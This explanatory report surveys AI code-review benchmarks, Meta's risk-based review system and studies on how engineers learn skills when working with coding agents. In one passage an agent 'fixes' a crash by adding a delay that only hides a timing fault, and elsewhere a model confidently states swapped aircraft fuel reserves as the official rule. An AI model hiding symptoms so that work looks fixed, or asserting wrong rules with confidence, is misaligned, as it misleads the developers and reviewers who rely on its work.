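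The AI reviewer gets the code as it stood at the time, along with the pull request's title and description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings with the most serious first, and three AI models vote on whether any finding describes the known bug.

The main measure is **recall within the top five**, the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the first five findings. The limit is five because developers have little time for long lists. An AI reviewer that listed the web shop's delivery mistake third would be credited with catching it, but not one that listed it seventh, behind six remarks about variable names.

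| Model, on public code | Bugs people found before merge | Bugs people found after merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The best result rose by 24 percentage points in five months, and models have improved further since July. A review by Claude Opus 5 cost about $3 and took just under ten minutes. The 64.2% is the most impressive figure, because the projects' own checks had already missed those bugs. It is much better evidence for handing over review than the 2022 and 2023 studies that Monperrus cited.

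Results were worse on the private code, where recall fell by up to 25.5%. In the private repositories, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but that difference explained only about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may come from the models' lack of undocumented knowledge about the company's systems. The models may also have been trained on some of the public projects, but they can't have been trained on the private code. A company with mostly private software should therefore expect less than 71.9%.

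### Which bugs AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the code. They also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as code, tests and settings. The reviewers missed more bugs in pull requests meant to fix another bug, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. They were also more likely to miss usability problems and less severe bugs.

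Across the six leading models, the AI reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The reviewers mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps ran any code. Running code could help, as in one task where Claude Opus 5 installed a set of development tools and proved that a required file was missing from the finished program.

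Some AI reviewers accepted the author's incorrect description of the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request description both explained what the code was supposed to do. The code didn't do it, but every model approved the faulty line. The web shop's agent could cause the same mistake by writing "excludes delivery" above a calculation that includes it.

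CRBugBench includes only bugs that someone has already noticed, described and fixed, so it can't measure how many undiscovered bugs an AI reviewer would miss. If undiscovered bugs are harder to detect, the reviewer's true recall is lower than its measured recall. The reviewer also gets no credit for finding one.

The test doesn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per task, and those that didn't match the known bug could have been other real problems or a waste of the author's time. In an OpenAI talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the speaker said that a model told to report every possible issue catches more bugs than one told to report only serious bugs, but also raises more unimportant points.

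In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had newer Claude models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a check of the results showed that 55 were wrong. At its best setting, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones. If one change in six is wrong, 91.2% of the changes such a reviewer accepts would be correct, up from 83.3% before review.

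However, the original request may not have required the behaviour in question for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which uses AI reviewers in its product. The company would have preferred a lower miss rate, so its commercial interest is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests with known bugs. They rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the bugs. A team that judged the tool by whether its developers liked the comments might be satisfied with it despite the bugs it missed. The best systems in the test found about a third of the bugs, though they used older models and simpler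 set-ups than the systems in CRBugBench.

### Why the second check has to be independent

Suppose 100 changes each contain one bug and an AI reviewer misses 28 of them, as the best one did in CRBugBench. A human reviewer who catches half of all bugs then examines the same changes. The number that escape depends on which half the person catches:

| How the person's misses relate to the AI reviewer's | Caught by the person among the 28 | Bugs that escape |
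|---|---|---|
| The person catches everything the AI reviewer misses | 28 | 0 |
| The misses are independent | 14 | 14 |
| The person is blind to the same bugs | 0 | 28 |

The person catches 50 bugs in all three cases, but in the last case the AI reviewer had already caught every one of them.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* gives a combined catch rate of 82.1% for people and Claude Opus 5, so about 18 bugs in 100 would escape both. This figure follows from the test's design. By definition, people had caught all of the bugs found before merge and none of those found after it. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs found after merge, and the average of 100% and 64.2% is 82.1%.

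By this calculation, people caught about 10 of the 28 bugs that the AI reviewer missed. If the misses had been independent, people would have caught 14, so people and AI reviewers seem to share some blind spots. The estimate depends on having equal numbers of the two kinds of bug, and it leaves out bugs that nobody found. At work, the overlap could be larger if people read the AI's review first, as Tufano and colleagues' experiment suggested.

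Using a different AI model as the second reviewer doesn't guarantee an improvement. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave two models 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a program, and the reviewing model could correct it but couldn't run it. These are the shares of final programs that passed hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
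|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's failed programs and broke 13 that had worked. Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but they were still slightly worse than the ones Claude wrote alone. A second model needs to be good at the task as well as different from the first. Bad reviews would probably do less damage in ordinary work, because an author can refuse a suggestion.

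CRBugBench also tested combining several reviews into one. Three reviews by the same model raised average recall from 57.3% to 60.8%, while three reviews by different models raised it to 59.8%. Mixing models did no better than repeating one in this test, which weakens the case that a panel of different AI reviewers would remove shared blind spots.

### What people and AI reviewers say in real reviews

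People and AI reviewers also comment on different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 public projects, from 2022 to November 2025. The study used a language model to sort the first comment in each conversation by type.

More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Another 4 to 6% shared knowledge of the project, such as pointing to existing code the author should follow. In the web shop, a human reviewer might ask "Does this total include delivery?" without knowing whether anything is wrong, and the author would discover the fault while looking for the answer.

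Human comments led to changes more often:

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about human-written code that led directly to a related change | 47.6% | 24.5% |
| Suggestions containing replacement code | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share of those suggestions adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |

These percentages work out to about 14,500 adopted suggestions each from people and AI reviewers, but developers also had to deal with roughly 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt. Filtering out weak suggestions would therefore save developers a lot of attention.

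Developers sometimes reject an AI reviewer's suggestion for reasons other than incorrect code. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of these cases. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the comment had still been useful. Developers considered 16.4% unnecessary or already dealt with.

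Adoption also depends on more than quality, because authors may find it easier to ignore an AI reviewer than a colleague who is waiting for an answer. Some comments from human accounts may also have been written with AI. The records end before the large improvements of 2026, so the adoption rates are probably out of date. The difference between the kinds of comments that AI and human reviewers make may last longer, because most AI reviewers are set up to look for problems and propose fixes, not to ask what the author intended.

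### Rules that nobody gave the reviewer

An AI reviewer can detect many mistakes using general knowledge of programming, but it can't detect when code breaks a business rule it hasn't been given. Zietsman (2026) tested this by planting bugs in short programs. The first five were textbook mistakes, such as miscalculating leap years, and Claude found all of them in each of five attempts.

The next five programs broke rules from particular industries. At first, a short description inside each program stated the rule, so Claude could compare the code with it. When Zietsman removed the descriptions and ran the test again, Claude still found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four attempts out of five. It never found the fifth, a method of estimating interest rates that is wrong by the conventions of the bond market. Nothing in that code looked suspicious, because it was tidy and its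 arithmetic was sound.

A third set of bugs went to four AI reviewers from different companies, each of which made five attempts:

| Rule that the program broke | Attempts that found the bug, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How an electricity bill is calculated | 20 |
| When the trading day for natural gas begins | 17 |
| How to check a ship's identification number | 15 |
| How much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry | 5 |
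| Which medical codes can't be a patient's main diagnosis | 0 |

In the aircraft program, the reserves for jet and piston aircraft were swapped. In all five attempts, Claude missed this and stated the swapped values as the official rule. Monperrus proposes bringing in a person when the AI reviewer is uncertain, but that wouldn't have helped here because Claude was confident.

Zietsman had also written executable specifications, examples of correct behaviour that a computer can run as tests, and they caught every planted bug. In the web shop, a test for the €96 order would fail on the agent's code even if no reviewer knew the rule.

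This comparison favours the specifications because their author knew where the bugs were, which a real team wouldn't. The experiments were also very small. All the industry rules had been published somewhere, so a newer model might know more of them, but no model can learn from public text how a particular shop settled a refund dispute. The experiments therefore support writing down rules like the shop's, but they don't show how many real bugs this would prevent.

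An AI reviewer can also use written rules that nobody has turned into tests. *SGCR* (2025) describes a system that compares code with specifications written by people, including business rules. According to Zietsman, developers adopted its suggestions 90.9% more often than those of an ordinary AI reviewer. This relative increase in adoption doesn't show that the system found more bugs.

### Choosing what people should check

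**By the risk of the change.** Meta has the most large-scale experience of using risk to decide which changes need human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, RADAR, which first excludes certain kinds of code, such as code covered by financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. An AI reviewer reads the changes below a set level of risk, and those that pass every check can go live without a human review or with one afterwards.

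By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The merged changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. Meta could therefore identify a large group of changes that rarely caused trouble, but the comparison doesn't show that AI review is safer than human review, because Meta chose the safest changes for RADAR. Meta later let the safest 50% of some kinds of change qualify instead of the safest 25%, and the rates stayed low, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

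Sorting changes with the risk model can also reduce how much people have to read. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and capturing 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, a person who reads the 100 flagged changes will see six of them, compared with an average of one for someone who reads 100 at random. But a reviewer can read a dangerous change and still miss the fault. One who spots half of the faults would stop three incidents, and the other 900 changes would still contain four.

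AI reviewers' most extreme weak spot so far is instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,962 confirmed concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to these files. Three AI reviewers raised only 1.3 to 3.9% of them. They mostly missed factual errors, outdated content and unnecessary instructions. The tools were designed to review code, so better prompts might help. For now, a person should read these changes, because one bad instruction can affect everything the agents write afterwards.

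A company shouldn't send people everything that AI reviewers find difficult, since people may find it difficult too. For example, Baum and colleagues' participants also missed more faults in large changes, so splitting up these changes would help more than adding a tired human reader. People are most useful where their strengths differ from the AI's. In CRBugBench, they were relatively better at finding maintainability problems, while AI reviewers were relatively better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. Nobody has yet tested whether assigning reviews on this basis reduces the number of faults that get past review.

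**Random sampling** is an inefficient way to catch faults, but it can reveal mistakes in the other methods. If a company's risk model wrongly treats price calculations as safe, engineers who read only high-risk changes will never find out. A random sample of the automatically approved changes will eventually include some of those calculations.

The sample has to be fairly large. If an engineer rereads 100 randomly chosen changes and finds no serious faults, a common statistical rule puts the true rate of serious faults probably below 3 in 100. If the engineer notices only half of the faults, the limit rises to about 6 in 100, which could still mean 600 faulty changes among 10,000 merged. The argument for sampling comes from statistics, not from trials with software teams. A company can also build a small version of CRBugBench from its past bugs and repeat the test whenever it changes models.

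An engineer who reads a diff checks one change. If the engineer instead writes down a rule, such as that delivery doesn't count towards the discount, a test can check every later change to the price calculation against it. Specifications are therefore most valuable for rules that matter often and that an AI reviewer can't guess. Zietsman's experiments support this use, but they were small and used planted bugs.

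Specifications help less with faults that appear only under heavy load, or with code that works but is badly organised. They also can't correct a bad decision. If the marketing manager had wanted delivery to count, a specification that excluded it would make the computer enforce the wrong rule every time.

Risk sorting has the strongest evidence, so it is a sensible way to allocate most human review. A company could keep a small part of its engineers' time for random checks and write a specification whenever a review uncovers an unwritten rule. It would then need fewer hours of human reading, but the remaining work would depend more on people who know which rules matter.

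## Training studies and hiring data: how the skill is learned and passed on

Today's senior engineers mostly learned what to look for by doing small jobs that agents can now do. *Coding With AI* (2025) describes how engineers in software companies usually start with single functions and small applications and later move on to whole systems. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed six experienced engineers in South Korea about how they learned. One had begun with minor tasks, studied tutorials on the side, and received harder work as colleagues came to trust the results. Another said that a senior is someone who knows how work should not be done, and that people learn this from bad examples.

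Agents affect each step of this path differently:

| Step | What a junior engineer learns | What changes with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing small changes | What the parts of the system do and how they fit together | The agent writes most of them |
| Getting comments from reviewers | What someone more experienced would have done | The comments concern code the junior didn't write |
| Fixing failures | How faults arise and how to trace them | The agent usually tries first |
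| Following experienced colleagues | Which questions to ask and when to refuse | Still possible, but seniors may discuss the work with an agent instead |

In the web shop, a junior engineer might once have written the discount rule by hand and got the delivery charge wrong. A reviewer would have pointed out the mistake, or the junior would have helped trace the lost money a month later. Either way, the junior would have remembered what "order total" contains.

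Yu and Moon found that juniors lose this work mainly because seniors now do it themselves with AI. A start-up founder who had let many juniors go reported "no impact whatsoever" on productivity. That may be true of this year's output, but the company is also no longer training those juniors to become seniors. An engineer at a large company, by contrast, said juniors' tasks and learning had hardly changed. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect junior work at such companies, though one interview can't establish this. They found their interviewees through personal and professional contacts, and the eight juniors they interviewed were students or recent graduates who hadn't yet started work.

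### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers still learn when AI helps them. Their 52 participants wrote Python code every week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio.

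The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but it was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the part of the quiz closest to code review. People who worked without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves, which probably taught them this skill.

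How people used the assistant mattered a great deal:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
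| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI, so using AI doesn't have to reduce learning. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so people who ask good questions may learn more with or without AI. Anthropic, which published a summary of the experiment, says the patterns don't show cause and effect. It sells a coding agent, so the overall result goes against its commercial interest.

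More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Senior engineers who must learn a new tool may therefore face the same problem as beginners.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions the popular reading of Shen and Tamkin's paper as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The experiment doesn't show that, because it covers only about an hour, tests memory minutes after the task, and uses an older model in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because people no longer need to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

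### Building a game with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that answered syntax questions and gave only short, generic snippets, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves.

The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code without being able to look at it, except for short extracts in some questions:

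| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

The second question exaggerates the loss of understanding, since people recognise code they typed. The result on the third is more worrying, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a piece of code is for can't judge whether it is right. The groups did equally well on the fourth question, which resembles judging a proposed change, but Balepur and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too easy.

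Next, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button and another way to win. This time they all had only the chatbot. Former agent users scored 3.8 percentage points higher on average, too little to distinguish from no difference. A statistical breakdown suggests why most of their earlier advantage disappeared:

- Starting from better code was worth about 17.7 points.
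- Understanding the code less well cost about 20.4 points.
- Other differences between the groups added about 6.5 points.

Together these make 3.8. The breakdown is less certain than the main result because Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the tools but not how well people understood their code.

Careful review helped somewhat. Seven agent users who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let changes through by sending their next instruction. The careful reviewers also knew more about programming beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. A junior who only reviews agents' code may therefore learn more slowly than one who also writes some.

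With the agent, students with little programming knowledge submitted code as accurate as that of the more knowledgeable students, but they understood it less well. A manager who looked only at merged pull requests could easily promote the wrong person. To find out who is ready to approve changes alone, the manager would have to ask candidates about the code or watch them fix something.

### How long the effect lasts

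Not all other experiments find a loss of learning, but some suggest it can last for days. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 first-year students three programming tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, while those who could only search the web scored 69%. On questions about the work straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the other group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot very little in between, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less in the first place.

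Bergh and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which beginners learning Python did better on their tasks with AI and remembered about as much as those without it, both immediately and a week later. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment with 32 students, in which those who relied more on AI learned less, though this may be because students who were already struggling asked it for more help.

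Across the studies, good work produced with AI is poor evidence of learning, but the results differ on how much learning AI prevents. Engineers usually need years to become senior, and none of these experiments followed anyone for that long. Some lost knowledge may not matter, such as a library's exact commands, which an engineer can look up. But reviewers need to be able to trace an error.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

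Even good training can't produce senior engineers if companies don't hire junior ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations with the most such tasks and grew by about 10% in the rest.

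Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young workers, not from young workers losing their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy.

The figure covers many occupations, including customer service, so it isn't a measurement of junior software engineers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also stress that it doesn't show how much of the gap AI caused. Their tests of other explanations had mixed results:

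| Other explanation | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | The gap remains after adjusting for them and kept widening after rates peaked |
| A slump in the technology industry | The gap remains without technology firms and computer jobs |
| More remote work | The gap remains after adjusting for it |
| Differences in education | The gap shrinks after adjusting for them |
| Trends that began before ChatGPT | Exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging at times, especially around the pandemic |

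According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. The gap has continued to widen, which weakens that explanation. The earlier declines in hiring are harder to dismiss. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers found declines in the United States and Britain starting in 2022, and ChatGPT didn't appear until November of that year. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

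Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where AI mainly supports the worker. This is their best evidence that AI had an effect. AI has therefore probably contributed to the gap, but how much is unknown.

A company that hires fewer juniors may not notice the consequences for years. Suppose it has 50 senior engineers, a tenth of them leave each year, and five juniors become senior each year, seven years after being hired. If it cuts junior hiring by a fifth, it still has 50 seniors after seven years, but about 46 after twelve. If it stops hiring juniors altogether, it has about 30 by then. It could recruit from competitors, but that won't work if they have made the same cuts.

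### Enrolment in autumn 2026

The supply of future engineers also depends on how many students choose to study computing. In autumn 2026, total enrolment at American colleges barely changed but the number of master's students fell sharply, according to The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026). The article lists uncertainty about AI in technology fields among the pressures on enrolment, along with the cost of study and limits on federal graduate loans. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose by 0.6%, according to National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

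Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025. These figures combine many subjects, so they don't show how much of the decline came from computing or how much AI caused.

Students who avoid computing may expect AI to take the jobs, or may have seen recent graduates struggle to find work, whatever the cause. The effect on companies would be slow, because most students who started a degree in autumn 2026 will graduate around 2030 and could become senior engineers several years later. Some people enter the profession from other subjects, so a fall in computing enrolment needn't mean an equal fall in the number of engineers.

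### Teaching juniors who work with agents

Russinovich and Hanselman, in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, want companies to keep hiring juniors and accept that these hires will reduce output at first. Trained senior engineers, called preceptors, would each teach three to five juniors on real products for at least a year. Juniors would direct agents, fix faults and review code alongside their preceptor. Coding assistants would have a mode that prompts juniors to attempt an answer before showing one. Preceptors would read the chat logs to see what the juniors had misunderstood.

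Hanselman said in an interview with Heavybit that the idea of preceptors comes from nursing, where hospitals judge them by whether they turn new nurses into fully capable ones. A software company would similarly have to reward teaching. A preceptor who spent three hours a week with each of four juniors would have 12 fewer hours a week to review or build software, and the best teachers are often the reviewers with the most code waiting for them.

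Russinovich and Hanselman report no trial of their programme. *Prompt Coach* (2026) tested a related idea, an AI tutor that teaches by asking questions. Fifteen professional developers wrote better instructions for AI after one hour with it. The trial didn't compare the tutor with other teaching, and writing better instructions is a different skill from finding faults in the AI's output.

Paired review, in which a senior and a junior examine the same change, is easier to arrange. The junior could write down any concerns before seeing the senior's, then ask about the ones they missed. In the web shop, the senior could explain why a harmless name like "order total" needs checking. Balepur and colleagues' file-by-file reviewers scored better, which gives this method slight, indirect support, but those students worked alone.

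A senior can also ask juniors to explain an agent's change before they submit it. Bergh and colleagues recommend that courses require students to explain and recall what they hand in, though they didn't test the effect. Getting an explanation from AI may not be enough. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six people who asked the agent to explain the project understood their code less well than those who used other kinds of instructions. But the two people in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked follow-up questions about generated code did very well. Both results could easily be due to chance.

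Juniors could practise on planted faults, which can't hurt customers. A company could give each junior ten past changes by agents, three of them faulty, and go through the answers together. Yu and Moon cite research by Kapur in which learners who first tried and failed to solve unfamiliar problems understood more than those who were taught first. Shen and Tamkin's debugging results fit that finding, but neither study measured whether such practice makes people better reviewers.

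A company with enough junior engineers could test any of these methods. It could give a randomly chosen half of the juniors an hour of practice a week, then compare how many planted faults each group finds in new code six months later.

### Passing on judgement through written rules

Seniors can also put what they know into specifications, automatic checks and agent instructions. Ferris and Bonilla's case study shows how a single mistake can lead to a lasting rule, though not whether such rules reduce faults. When the operator of the healthcare platform confirmed a fault, an agent fixed it, looked for similar faults elsewhere and, where it made sense, added a test. The coding agent reread the project's rulebook at the start of each session.

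*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested agent instructions more directly. It compared agents with no instruction file against agents with several kinds, including personalised files that AI generated from individual developers' past sessions. A generic file led to the highest task-completion score but also the most code churn, and every kind of file made agents change more code than they did without one. Instructions may therefore improve the result and still leave more for people to review. Because the personalised files came from past sessions, the test doesn't show how well agents would work with rules that a senior engineer had written deliberately.

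Exact rules, such as the ones Zietsman turned into tests, are the easiest to pass on this way. Judgement is harder to write down. In an example from Russinovich and Hanselman, an agent dealt with a crash by adding a short delay to the code. The crash came from two processes whose timing could clash, so the delay only hid the fault.

A senior could respond with a rule against adding delays. But in another case, the engineer told the agent to add delays because they made a similar fault appear more often, which made it easier to find. A better rule would allow delays for finding a fault but forbid them as a fix. Even that rule wouldn't cover other ways of hiding a symptom, such as the larger memory limit that Böckeler rejected.

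| Easier to write down | Has so far needed practice |
|---|---|
| What "order total" includes | Suspecting that a familiar name may mean something else |
| Which changes need a second approval | Noticing that a change is riskier than it looks |
| How to restore a backup | Thinking to ask whether anyone has tried |
| A list of past faults and their causes | Recognising the same cause behind a new symptom |

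When someone explains why a change felt wrong, part of that judgement becomes a rule or an example that agents and juniors can use. Models may also learn more of this judgement themselves. But people still have to notice the first case of a new problem and judge when an old rule no longer applies, so written rules reduce the need for experienced engineers without removing it.

### Whether seniors keep their own skill

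Senior engineers who direct agents all day may gradually lose the skills that made them good reviewers, as Bainbridge's work on automation would predict. *Agents That Teach* (2026) also argues that skills deteriorate without practice, but its main experimental example is Shen and Tamkin's study, which measured how well people learned Trio, a programming library new to them, in an hour. The study did not test whether people get worse at finding faults in familiar code.

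*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites research suggesting that people may not notice when AI weakens their skills. If so, asking senior engineers won't be enough to tell whether their skills have declined. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study judged their own understanding fairly accurately, but they had just finished one small project. A slow decline over several years is probably harder to notice.

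Reviewing and directing agents also exercises some skills. An engineer who questions plans and investigates outages may stay good at both while becoming slower at writing code by hand. That slowdown might not matter much, but losing the ability to trace a fault that the agents can't explain would be more dangerous. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) quotes a junior engineer who looks at Instagram while the agent works. A senior who does the same gets little practice, even if the company records many hours of supervised coding.

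To find out whether senior engineers get worse at tracing faults when they stop writing code, a company could give them a fault to trace without AI once or twice a year and compare those who still write code with those who only direct agents. The comparison would be more reliable if the company tested everyone before their roles changed, since the people who stop coding may differ from the start. It would also have to make sure nobody used AI during the test. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about a third of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway.
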